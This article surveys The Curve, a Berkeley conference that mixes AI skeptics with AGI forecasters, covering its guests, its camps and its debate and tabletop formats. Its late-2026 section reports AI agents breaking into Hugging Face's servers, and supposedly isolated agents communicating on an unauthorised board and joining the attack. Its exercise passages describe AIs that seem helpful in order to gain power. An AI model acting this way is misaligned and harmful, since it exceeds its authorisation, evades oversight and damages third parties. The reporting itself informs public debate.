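# Conferences that bring AI skeptics together with people who expect AGI soon

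## What mixed AI conferences are and why they began

A mixed AI conference is a gathering whose organisers deliberately invite people who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence will advance and how dangerous it is. Most events in the field draw a narrower group. Founders and investors go to industry summits, researchers go to academic meetings, and people who worry about AI killing everyone go to workshops with others who share that worry. The best-documented exception is The Curve, which has met in Berkeley, California, for one weekend each autumn since 2024. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, the think tank that now runs it, lists earlier guests in *Past editions*. They include OpenAI's chief strategy officer, the president of a teachers' union, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for arguing that today's AI is overhyped. Most of what outsiders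 know about these weekends comes from the organisers or from people who chose to attend, and neither group is neutral about their value.

### The camps, and the disputes they run together

Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary, so a forecast means little unless it states which one it uses. People with short timelines expect AGI or something stronger within a few years, though their estimates differ. Eli Pariser's *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (2026) describes a panel premised on "clearly superhuman capabilities" being in general use by the third quarter of 2027. At the same event Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, talked about a "minimum viable superintelligence", a system that handles text, images and sound,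 works alone for long periods and keeps learning. She guessed it would take five to ten years, one of the longer estimates at the event.

Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, and many of them work at the companies that build those systems. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few restrictions. Online they often go by e/acc, for "effective accelerationism", and call their opponents decels or doomers. Accelerationists also have money. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, his account of the 2025 conference, Pariser noted that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others were launching a $100 million political committee to oppose AI regulation.

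"Skeptic" is the most ambiguous of these labels because it can refer to doubts about how fast AI will advance, how dangerous it is, or what governments should do about it. Someone who has one of these doubts may not have the others.

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, interviewed Marcus by email after attending the first Curve, for Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (2024). Marcus told him that powerful AI will arrive but that generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, is very unlikely to deliver it. He is skeptical about how soon it will come, or at least about the current approach. Yet he also wants a dedicated AI regulator and insists that nobody can guarantee these systems will be honest or harmless. On policy he is closer to the safety researchers than to the accelerationists, who don't share his pessimism about the technology.

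The "normal technology" view, which the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor helped to originate, holds that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity and the internet did, and will stay under human control. Pariser, who watched Kapoor on stage in 2025, came away believing that normal technologists expect considerably faster change than most people who don't follow AI do. He thought outsiders misread the view when they took it as a forecast of slow progress in the laboratories, as they tend to. Normal technologists think recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human work, is a long way off, if it ever comes.

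People who agree on how fast AI will advance can also disagree about how dangerous it is. At the same 2025 event, the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher. Lee's argument did not depend on AI progress being slow. He argued that intelligence alone would not let a superintelligence take over, because the world is chaotic and other AIs, perhaps slightly less intelligent but still vigilant, would be trying to stop it. *Bending the Curve* (Mowshowitz, 2025) is an account of that weekend by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who puts the chance of AI doom above one half. It quotes a pseudonymous attendee, Deepfates, who agrees with people worried about AI on nearly every fact. By Mowshowitz's reading, Deepfates fully expects AIs to end up running the world and thinks this is fine.

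Fear of AI doesn't determine which policies people support, either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, closed the 2025 conference by saying he was afraid of scheming, self-improving models. The first questioner asked why, in that case, he was building them. According to Pariser, Clark answered that Anthropic had to expose the dangers openly from the frontier so that governments would regulate them. A year later, two speakers in a debate on slowing AI development both saw a "narrow path" between too much government control and too little. Pariser reports that one wanted urgent legislation from Congress, while the other wanted liability rules and an insurance pool that every laboratory would have to join, with regulation as the last resort.

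Financial doubt is also a separate matter, since someone can expect Nvidia's share price to collapse and AGI to arrive in the same year. In November 2026, the technology newsletter Newcomer polled the audience at its Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a San Francisco industry event. Eighty percent of respondents thought the AI industry was in a bubble, but few people there doubted the size of the opportunity.

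Matching opponents is therefore harder than it sounds, because an organiser who seats "a skeptic" beside "a believer" may have paired two people who agree on the question they came to argue about. Similarly, if a guest changes their mind about how fast AI will advance, we learn very little about how dangerous they think it is and nothing about which bill they would vote for.

### The problem the organisers wanted to fix

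The clearest statement of purpose came some months after the first edition, from Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded Writely, the start-up that became Google Docs. In Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025), he compared two forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and others, had superintelligence arriving in as little as three years. A podcast interview with two researchers from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, was titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Newman, who had worked in technology for forty years, thought the two sets of forecasters equally qualified and could not see how their numbers related. The forecasts differ by even more than the dates suggest, because superintelligence would be more powerful than AGI.

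Newman attributed the problem to people spending most of their time "in bubbles", surrounded by others with the same viewpoint, incentives and expertise, with too little information passing between bubbles. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, which he set up in response, likewise complains in its mission statement that industry leaders, safety researchers, civil society groups and policymakers "work in parallel". He worried mainly that officials cannot tell which disagreements matter when experts talk past one another, and he blamed this confusion for the failure to pass even basic transparency rules.

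Newton saw something similar from outside the organising team. His main lesson from the first Curve was an "enormous disconnect" between AI's external critics, who publish on social networks and in newsletters, and its internal critics, who work on the technology in or around the companies. In his caricature, the external critics think AI is fake and sucks, while the internal critics think it is real and dangerous. Newton's essay argues for the second view, so his sketch of the first is ungenerous. But his picture of two groups of critics who rarely meet fits Newman's. The divide is also partly geographical, because so many of the insiders live and work in the Bay Area. After one edition, the policy analyst Sam Hammond described Berkeley as "subcultures within subcultures" in a testimonial that the organisers printed in Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025).

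The evidence for this diagnosis is weak. Nobody cited here measured who talks to whom. Newman was founding an organisation to solve the problem he described, and Newton was generalising from a weekend and the messages in his inbox. The diagnosis is plausible, and people in several camps recognise it, but the evidence supports little more than that.

The solution was to bring people together in person. Newman expected people to call this obvious, and replied that sometimes nobody does a thing "because it's too obvious". He added that, besides booking the room, his team picks a topic, chooses the group and prepares in advance so that the discussion has a goal. The conference's stated aims are to share knowledge, explore disagreements, build bridges and make progress towards solutions. A weekend could succeed in sharing knowledge without changing anyone's mind, which is much harder. The organisers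 also ask that guests already expect AI to be transformative, so the event was never designed to bridge the widest gap that Newton saw.

### Who runs The Curve, and how large it is

The first edition of The Curve took place before the institute was founded. Newman writes that Rachel Weinberg "founded and ran" it. Manifest, a festival about forecasting and prediction markets, lists her on its team page as a co-founder of Manifund and a software engineer there. Manifund funds charitable projects and has ties to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do most good. In June 2024, Weinberg and two colleagues put on that year's Manifest for about 600 people at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. In *Manifesting Manifest*, Weinberg (2024) wrote that she was 21 and that her husband and co-organiser, Austin Chen, believed everyone should be invited. The Curve,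 held five months after Manifest, instead filled most of its places by invitation.

Her prospectus for sponsors, The Curve's *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, announced a conference for 150 people on 22–24 November 2024 and promised "safety, slow down, open source, and progress advocates alike". The organisers later said 220 people came.

In 2025 Newman, Weinberg and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman founded the Golden Gate Institute for AI in San Francisco and made The Curve its flagship conference. Newman became chairman and president, Weinberg became director of events, and Stinebrickner-Kauffman, who had run a social-impact venture fund, became chief executive. The institute also holds smaller meetings and publishes the newsletter *Second Thoughts*. The Packard Foundation has given it $450,000 in core support.

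The Golden Gate Institute for AI and Manifund hosted the second edition on 3–5 October 2025. They planned for 250 people. Pariser's account and the organisers' *Reflections on The Curve* both put attendance at about 350. The third edition ran on 2–4 October 2026, and the institute's event page, *The Curve*, lists it as the sole host. The only estimate of that edition's size is Pariser's "a few hundred people".

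The second and third editions of The Curve met at Lighthaven, which Pariser describes as a quirky cluster of houses converted into small conference spaces, many about the size of a living room. The blogger hashcollision writes in *Inside the Minds Building the Future* that effective altruists and rationalists run the venue. (Rationalists are an online and Bay Area community devoted to clear reasoning that worried about AI long before most people did.) Lighthaven has also hosted the Progress Conference, where the mood about technology is much more optimistic and where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a keynote in 2025. Even so, skeptics who come to The Curve are visiting a space run by a community other than their own.

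### How the dividing line moved

Zvi Mowshowitz attended all three editions of the conference. By his account, the 2024 edition brought "the worried and e/accs" together, the main divide in 2025 was between San Francisco and Washington, and by 2026 much of the alarm about AI was widely shared.

Mowshowitz writes in *Bending the Curve* that the organisers billed the first Curve conference as doomers against accelerationists. Newton, who attended looking for that clash, could not recall anyone saying that AI development should speed up. Some accelerationists may have attended without sharing their views around him, but the event may have been closer to a meeting of worried people who disagreed about how worried to be.

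By October 2025 Mowshowitz thought the old quarrel between accelerationists and people worried about AI had largely ended. People had debated trade-offs the previous year, but he now saw almost none left to debate in the measures that had any chance of passing. He wrote that the two groups mostly got along, since both thought the rest of the world had gone mad. His main criticism that year was of the federal government, which he saw as hostile to nearly any safety measure and far too close to the chipmaker Nvidia. Pariser's report from the same weekend is much calmer. He heard of a friendly session between former Biden and current Trump advisers, and sensed considerable continuity between the two administrations. Both men could be right, since officials can be friendly on a panel and still block safety bills.

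The mood changed again in 2026. Mowshowitz found lab employees "freaking out" and visitors from Washington more hopeful than he had expected. He attributed the change to several events that summer and autumn, mainly the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Pariser describes people as warm and chatty on the surface, with fear "bordering on panic" underneath. He quotes a lab leader who said the incident had substantially raised his concern about losing control.

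Not everyone shared this view, though. Mowshowitz complained that plenty of guests still expected something like normal technology, and that some of the more senior ones were less aware of the situation than the old crowd. The speaker list included the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that Andreessen co-founded. The guest list also changed every year, so part of the shift in opinion may have come from different people attending rather than from anyone changing their mind.

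### AI itself by late 2026

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, were also becoming more capable, which helps explain later shifts of opinion. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Criminals were also using agents by then. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), Google's analysts found at least one case in which no human was needed to turn a new software patch into a working attack, and the FBI warned on 13 November of ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that criminals had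 used since at least August. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported that Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents that month; four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was by then warning that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). These events proved wrong the skeptics who had doubted that agents could do such things, but not those who doubt that machines are the ones to fear. A *Washington Post* analysis, relayed in *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* by the Greek news site enikos.gr, pointed out that OpenAI's researchers had told their models to find and exploit software flaws, even if they never authorised what followed.

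## Who is invited and which skeptics are missing

Anyone could apply to attend The Curve in 2026, but the organisers chose who got in. The Golden Gate Institute for AI described the weekend as "invitation only", though its event page had forms for applying and for recommending a friend or colleague. The staff picked guests to "mix views, expertise, and spheres of influence". Selecting for influence makes sense as a way to get lab leaders and legislators talking, but it is an odd way to find the best arguments. An unknown skeptic with a good argument probably had a harder time getting in than a famous one.

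### From application to ticket

The organisers told readers of Second Thoughts that the 2025 application would take two to ten minutes. For 2026 they set deadlines of 1 July, 21 August and 9 September, raised the price at each deadline, and warned that they might not review later applications. Successful applicants received an invitation and had two weeks to buy a ticket, or longer if they asked. Journalists applied the same way as everyone else and wore a press badge by default.

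Individual tickets cost $450 by the July deadline, $600 by the August one and $1,200 by the September one. Institutional tickets rose from $750 to $2,000 over the same period, and supporter tickets from $2,000 to $6,000. The price covered seven meals and 24-hour access to the venue. The institute offered discounts to people who could not afford the full price and, "in rare cases", help with travel. It also sought money from sponsors, partly to help such people attend.

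Other AI events use price to choose their attendees. Newcomer's *Emmett Shear + Founders of Simile, SambaNova & WorkOS to Lead Discussions* listed Cerebral Valley AI Summit prices from $199 for founders to $2,999 for people in professional services or business development, with most others paying $1,299. Newcomer evidently wanted founders more than people with something to sell. The Curve's staff hand-pick attendees instead. In *Bending the Curve*, Mowshowitz wrote that he appreciated the lack of venture capital and pitching at the 2025 event, where the only pitch he heard all weekend was for a nonprofit.

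Money is probably a smaller obstacle than selection, at least for people who live nearby. The event page gives no acceptance rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff turn skeptics down or skeptics never apply.

### The premise that guests share

The institute also says that participants share "the expectation that AI will be a transformative technology", are actively trying to shape its course, excel in their field, and are open to learning from one another. The 2025 announcement had nearly the same list. But in 2025 the organisers asked how to achieve the best outcomes from "advanced AI", and in 2026 they asked about "transformative AI" instead, wording that already assumes AI will be transformative.

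The institute doesn't define "transformative", so someone who thinks AI will matter as much as electricity, but will take forty years to do so, can honestly claim to share the expectation. So can someone who is sure that no AI will ever seize power. The wording therefore admits people who doubt the speed or the danger, but it tends to leave out people who think the technology is overrated, for instance because they regard chatbots as a sales pitch or expect the boom to have little lasting effect. The requirement to be shaping AI's course also counts against them, since few people plan how to steer a technology they consider a fad.

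Hostility to AI does not rule out an invitation. Joe Allen, who covered transhumanism for the right-wing show *War Room*, gave a talk in 2025 about how the MAGA movement sees AI, and he is also on the 2026 speaker list. Mowshowitz, who missed the talk, noted that many people in that movement "really dislike AI". Because they take AI seriously, they meet the organisers' condition more easily than people who are indifferent to it.

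Attendees disagree about how one-sided the mix of guests is. Timothy Lee wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that many people at the 2025 edition were "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. He thought skeptics who find AI "practically useless" were less well represented. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve* that everyone there was "totally convinced that AGI is coming soon". Mowshowitz, by contrast, kept meeting people who denied that AI would automate research, or who discussed futures in which it hadn't happened.

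Lambert and Mowshowitz may both have described their own weekends accurately. Lambert spent his in debates about timelines, while Mowshowitz tried to avoid those and went to sessions on education, White House AI policy and the EU's code of practice for advanced AI. Mowshowitz suggested that people had sorted themselves into different conferences within the conference. This explanation doesn't undermine Lee's narrower observation, because neither man reported meeting anyone who thought AI was useless.

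The conference may once have drawn stronger skeptics. Mowshowitz recalled that people at the 2024 edition often claimed AI wouldn't even be as big as the internet. By October 2025, he thought that soon nobody would be able to say so seriously. Some of the 2024 skeptics may have changed their minds, and others may not have come back.

### Four kinds of skeptic

Casey Newton's essay after the first Curve divided AI's critics into two camps. Benjamin Riley replied with *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), which proposed at least nine groups, according to Willison (2024). Simon Willison, a programmer, agreed that he was one of the "Technical AI Skeptics", who enjoy finding flaws in AI systems but think it is worth understanding what the systems can do. Four categories are enough for judging a guest list: people who doubt AI's future abilities, people who doubt that society will adopt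 it quickly, people who doubt that it will cause a catastrophe, and critics who care most about the harm it does now.

Gary Marcus is the best-known guest who doubts the technology's capabilities. He wrote in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that he had been publicly stating his views on neural networks since 1992, and that the chief executives of Microsoft and Google had recently reached similar conclusions about the limits of language models. The institute names him among its earlier guests but not among the 2026 speakers.

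Lambert is a milder case. He did not expect AI to fully automate the work of an AI researcher within five to ten years. He thought models would be awful at the kind of science people most admire, in which someone immersed in a field has a brilliant insight. He also expected progress to slow as AI systems became more complicated to build and run. Yet he thought that within one to three years, tools would automate 80 to 90 percent of what research engineers at AI companies do. In most groups, that forecast would make him the optimist about AI progress. At The Curve he had dinner with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, and found that they agreed on much of this, though their dates differed slightly.

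Lee, another skeptic, wrote in *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress* (2025) that the predictions in *AI 2027* had not convinced him and that there would be no "fast takeoff" in 2027.

**Adoption.** Sayash Kapoor, who spoke in 2025, is the clearest example of someone who expects AI to spread slowly. The programme also included several economists, such as Chad Jones of Stanford, who was due to present new work on AI and growth. Mowshowitz complained that speakers kept citing "bottlenecks" as a reason AI would add at most half a percentage point or one point to annual economic growth. He wrote that spending on AI infrastructure had already overtaken those forecasts, and that he couldn't remember one economist admitting it. His objection is hasty, because building data centres raises GDP while the money is being spent but is little evidence of how much more productive other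 firms will become once they use AI, which is what bottlenecks would slow.

**Catastrophe.** Lee also doubts that a superintelligence could take over, and he defended that view on stage in 2025. Matt Perault and Neil Chilson, who both spoke in 2026, may also doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. They run AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz and the Abundance Institute, respectively, but a job title is weak evidence of what someone believes.

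People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe may be scarcer at The Curve than elsewhere. A writer at Slow Boring, a politics newsletter, argued that most people who reject AI doom do so because they doubt that AI is very powerful, not because they are optimists. Some of them think AI is a bubble about to burst. This is one commentator's impression, with no survey to support it. But if it is right, a conference that screens out people who doubt AI's power also screens out many who doubt its danger, even though the organisers never ask about danger.

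Critics of AI's present harms are fairly well represented. Earlier guests included Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at UC Berkeley's Labor Center, and Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology. Givens wrote in Second Thoughts that she went in 2025 to make more people care about what personalised AI will do to privacy. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, gave a talk the same weekend. Mowshowitz reports that she called for guardrails and thought Character.ai, a service for chatting with invented characters, was terrible, but considered ChatGPT a fine tool and worried little about cheating. He was unimpressed and thought parts of her talk sounded like a plea to protect jobs.

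The 2026 speakers included Julianna Arnold of Parents RISE! and the Princeton sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. According to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025), Tufekci had asked nearly 10,000 people at a machine-learning conference, "Are We Having the Wrong AI Nightmares?"

The skeptics notably missing are those who argue both that AI is causing harm now and that it is largely hype. On 2 October 2025, the afternoon before that year's Curve opened, UC Berkeley held a roundtable on *The AI Con*, a book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Hanna was on the panel with Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the big AI companies, and four others. DeLong (2025), in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, thought the panel said many interesting and true things. Neither Bender nor any of the six panelists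 appears among the guests and speakers the institute has named for any edition. Both events were in Berkeley, so distance can't have been the reason. The organisers may never have invited them, or they may have declined.

### The published speakers of 2026

The institute's event page for 2026 listed 88 speakers. The count below includes each person once, under the first employer listed beside their name, and ignores former jobs. The OpenAI Foundation counts as an AI company. Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal, counts as a university, and Helen Toner's centre at Georgetown counts as a think tank. Self-employed writers and podcast hosts count as media. "Other" covers grant-makers, investors, a charity and a few people whose employer was unclear or fitted no other category.

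| Type of employer | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | 26 |
| AI companies | 17 |
| Universities | 13 |
| Media and independent writers | 11 |
| Government | 7 |
| Labour | 2 |
| Other | 12 |

Twelve of the 17 company speakers came from Anthropic, OpenAI (including its foundation) and Google DeepMind. The seven government speakers were two members of the House of Representatives and five people from state governments, so the list had no serving official from the federal executive branch. The two labour speakers were April Verrett, president of the service workers' union SEIU, and Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute. Anton Korinek and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, counted here as company speakers, also have university posts, and counting them as academics would give companies and universities 15 speakers each.

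Employers are also a poor guide to people's opinions. The largest group includes both the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and Chilson's Abundance Institute, which wants new technology to spread.

Pariser put attendance at a few hundred, so the count of 88 listed speakers leaves out most of the people there. The speaker list was also incomplete. The event page included the note "many more to come", and Pariser mentions a session in which Congressman Ro Khanna, who isn't listed, called for a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement. The Golden Gate Institute for AI advertised Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, on its home page, but he isn't on the event page's list. The speakers are probably older and more prominent than the other guests. Pariser guessed that the median age of the lab employees and researchers was around 30.

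### What the filter buys, and what it costs

The organisers compare their guests to the blind men in the parable, who each feel one part of an elephant. The blind men all accept that there is an elephant. Similarly, guests who already agree that AI matters can skip that argument and discuss what to do, which is roughly the case for filtering the guest list. Policy analyst Sam Hammond wrote after the 2025 edition that the topic easily becomes speculative but that his sessions had been "surprisingly concrete and actionable". His praise is weak evidence on its own, because he is a repeat guest and the organisers published it. Still, a shared premise could plausibly help, since a workshop on how to regulate self-improving AI would not get far if half the participants thought such AI was impossible.

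According to Pariser, one 2026 panel opened with a scenario in which AI agents write most of the code in early 2027, run most of the experiments by the middle of the year and set the research agenda by the end. This let the panel go straight to how anyone might monitor or stop such a progression, but most people he spoke with seemed to accept the dates. Lambert had warned about this habit a year earlier. He was glad that people were taking the long term seriously, but he saw a risk in so many of them treating one sequence of events as certain and debating only when it would arrive.

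The case against inviting only people who expect AI to transform society is that many informed people outside the conference think it won't. An official who attends to learn where experts disagree will hear only from people who think AI is very important. She may conclude that all serious experts agree on this, when the agreement she saw is partly a result of how the organisers chose the guests.

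How much this matters depends on which skeptics are missing. After the Hugging Face break-in, the claim that AI is practically useless is very hard to defend, and spending a weekend refuting it would be a waste. But people who call AI overrated also make claims that the break-in doesn't refute, such as that the revenue will never justify the spending, or that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Those arguments are worth discussing at an event about AI's biggest questions, and people who don't expect AI to be transformative can make them well. Reserving a dozen places for such people would be easy for the organisers and would hardly disrupt the other guests' work.

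Some of the missing skeptics might refuse to come. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, a reply to Newton's essay, a critic of the technology industry complained that skeptics are "frequently excluded from the conversation" until the harm is too obvious to ignore. The writer also accused the industry of cultivating its own critics, who obscure the root of the problem. Skeptics who believe that have a reason to distrust an invitation to spend a weekend with Anthropic and OpenAI staff.

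## How the disagreement is organised: debates, exercises and privacy rules

The organisers of The Curve put together a full programme but encourage guests to skip it, because they think people get more out of small groups and one-on-one talks. The Golden Gate Institute for AI therefore gives everyone a roster to help them find the people they most need to meet, and keeps the venue open late. The sessions are mostly workshops, debates and fireside chats (relaxed interviews in front of an audience). After most talks, the speaker holds office hours, when guests can ask questions at leisure. Some of the programme comes from guests. Before the 2025 edition, Second Thoughts asked for proposals for anything that "productively engages a room full of people", including sessions the proposer did not want to lead.

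### Staged debates

In a staged debate, two people with opposing views argue in front of an audience. The best result is finding a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Listeners can then look for evidence on that question, even if neither debater has changed their mind.

The October 2026 debate at The Curve about slowing AI development came close to this. The subject had become respectable by then. Pariser reports that more than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's pioneers, spent the conference urging panelists to slow AI development.

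Both debaters feared that one party would get sole control of a very powerful technology. Too much regulation would give that control to the government, while too little could give it to a single company or a single government, which would hold power "akin to one person having power over the Internet". Both saw a "narrow path" between these dangers but disagreed about how to stay on it.

One speaker wanted Congress to legislate urgently, so that research would not advance faster than people's ability to make the most advanced AI safe for wide use. The other wanted to rely mainly on liability and insurance, which would put pressure on laboratories without giving the government more power. Under liability rules, a laboratory pays for the harm its models do. An insurer that may have to cover those payments has a reason to inspect laboratories before insuring them and to charge careless ones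 more. The same speaker proposed a mutual insurer through which all the laboratories would pool their risk, so each would have a financial interest in its rivals' safety. Regulation would be a last resort for risks that nobody can insure, such as biological ones.

Pariser thought insurance could help but found it implausible that insurance alone would work fast enough. Legal risk builds up slowly, he wrote, and for social media it took more than 15 years. One of the debaters pointed out that nobody knows how to price a policy when the risks include "maybe we all die".

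That remark weakens the case for insurance more than Pariser's point about timing does. The speaker who favoured insurance had already accepted regulation for uninsurable risks. If nobody can price the risk of losing control of AI, that risk is uninsurable too, and by the speaker's own rule regulators should handle it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether insurers can make laboratories guard against a catastrophe whose odds nobody knows.

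Perhaps they can, because an insurer worried about another break-in like the one at Hugging Face might demand tighter security, which would also make a worse escape less likely. But this would work only if premiums for the smaller accidents were high enough to matter to very rich companies, which seems doubtful. The argument about timing is weaker because it applies to both sides. Someone who expects the danger in 2027 also has to explain how Congress would pass a law by then.

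A separate panel, on stopping recursive self-improvement, struggled with the more basic question of at what point a law should apply, since AI already writes code, monitors experiments and sometimes conceives them. One panelist nonetheless said self-improvement could be regulated, called it "straightforwardly a bad idea", and suggested letting laboratories use a model for their own research only after it had been public for some months. This would delay when each new model starts helping to build its successor. Regulators could at least check a release date, although the rule might tempt laboratories to release models sooner.

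Debates can also fail when no opponents attend, or when those who do are too polite. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI 92 behind the curve*, wrote that the first edition felt like "a normal Lighthaven conference", without dramatic arguments with accelerationists. He was partly sorry, because he learned less about their best arguments and how to persuade them. A guest called Anton, who sounded maddening online, was "totally reasonable" in person.

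Another debate, in 2025, was closer to a negotiation. According to Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future*, the speakers discussed a "grand bargain" in which safety advocates would get federal regulation of the most advanced models and accelerationists would get a federal law overriding the state AI laws they detest. The writer thought such a deal was fundamentally good and hoped it would unite the conference's guests against "political grifters and growing technosceptical forces". But outsiders would bear much of the burden, because states would lose laws they had passed and people who distrust the technology would face a united opposition. The two camps' agreement is weak evidence that the deal is fair, since they can easily agree to terms that hurt others.

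Unlike researchers in an adversarial collaboration, debaters don't have to agree beforehand on what evidence would settle the question. In 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Daniel Kokotajlo instead used their session to look for what they agreed on.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments, companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves, and work through an imagined future turn by turn. This requires them to make decisions, not just defend opinions as they would in a debate.

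Two groups at the 2024 Curve played Kokotajlo's exercise, which imagines a very rapid rise in AI's abilities (a "takeoff") in 2026. Mowshowitz played OpenAI, which in practice meant guessing what Sam Altman would do. A die roll then removed Altman from control of a newly combined American AI project, and Mowshowitz ended up playing Elon Musk. At one point he and others told the president they were worried about the AIs' goals, but the player in that role was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. The player representing NATO and other US allies kept joking about how irrelevant those allies had made themselves.

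The game ended well for humanity, but only because a die roll had given the AIs good goals. Mowshowitz thinks bad goals are far more likely in such a scenario, and he wrote that the pause the players eventually agreed on was too loose to have worked. The players' decisions are more informative than the ending. They handed power to the AIs because they expected rivals to do so anyway, and the AIs only had to seem helpful. Mowshowitz came away thinking the pressure to hand over power was even stronger than he had realised. He also noticed how much depended on assumptions about the technology, such as when AI becomes superhumanly persuasive.

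Those assumptions are a problem for a mixed audience. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an exercise with a dozen people in which the writer played a rogue AI. The participants assumed from the start that AI would develop as fast as in *AI 2027*, with superhuman AI by the end of 2027. A skeptic can play such a game in good faith and learn how a government might react to superhuman AI, but she won't learn whether it is coming, which is the part she doubts. A vivid exercise may still make it feel more likely, so it is worth asking people who say that an exercise changed their minds exactly what they learned from it.

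Players may also misjudge the people they portray. The president's decision to ignore the warning reflected one conference guest's beliefs about presidents. Mowshowitz wanted to see people with national-security experience play, and had heard that one such game had a rather hopeful outcome.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near could take part without pretending otherwise, because criminals were already using AI agents in attacks by late 2026.

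*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a stranger scenario, a robot insurgency, in which the players formed a mock National Security Council committee and recommended a US response. Running one scenario several times makes it easier to tell a pattern from chance. RAND published reports on both sets of exercises, so people who didn't attend can criticise them. The Curve's organisers could easily publish reports too.

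### Workshops, talks and late nights

A workshop starts from a shared problem and should end with something people can use, such as a draft rule. Mowshowitz reports that the policy discussions he joined in 2026 were mostly about how to pace AI development if one wanted to. This question suits a workshop because people can help design a way to slow development without being sure that anyone will need it. But guests who think slowing development is harmful may stay away, and the rest can then mistake a design they all like for one that could pass.

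Talks are better for teaching than for arguing. *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025), written by someone who helped run that year's conference in exchange for attending, describes most talks as either telling policy people about AI's capabilities and risks or teaching technical people how "frustratingly complicated" policy is. The discussion afterwards can be worth more to the speaker than the talk. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, told Second Thoughts that people from AI companies and civil society gave her dozens of concrete ideas for protecting students, including some her union hadn't considered. She would probably have heard fewer in a debate.

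Audience questions can also expose a disagreement between people who seem to be on the same side. At a 2024 question-and-answer session on the view that AI will kill everyone, Mowshowitz saw where his reasoning differs from that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the view's best-known proponent, although both men think catastrophe is likely.

Interviews are gentler still. According to Pariser, the most crowded session of 2025 was Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman's interview with Joe Allen, the critic of transhumanism. An interview gives a guest with an unfamiliar worldview time to explain it without having to win an argument, but if the interviewer doesn't challenge the guest, probably nobody will.

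The organisers prefer unplanned conversations to any of these formats. Helen Toner's strongest memory of the 2025 edition was of kneeling by a firepit, in two conversations at once. A renowned researcher was explaining his unconventional approach to building safe superintelligent AI while she harangued a younger researcher over his claim that bears can learn to juggle. Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, talked one afternoon with someone convinced that AI agents are the future of education, and moments later with Weingarten, who wants human teachers to stay in charge.

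The helper guessed that this socialising did more good than anything else at the conference, and that guests from opposing camps could relax and meet each other because the organisers had chosen everyone so carefully. This is a plausible defence of the guest list, but it comes from someone who spent the days looking after one room and the evenings making friends.

Conversations without a moderator can also be unproductive. In 2024 Mowshowitz tried to convince people that AI could become far more persuasive than any human, and admitted that his arguments were "highly unpersuasive". After the 2025 edition he wrote that every substantive conversation had made him smarter, but he couldn't say that in 2026. Some conversations that year left him scared, frustrated or disappointed, and in technical discussions he kept hearing "tired talking points" from past years. Mowshowitz takes a side in these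 disputes, so some of these talking points may be positions that he considers refuted but their holders don't. Even so, it is a bad sign that a regular guest says he is learning less from the people he disagrees with.

### The Chatham House Rule

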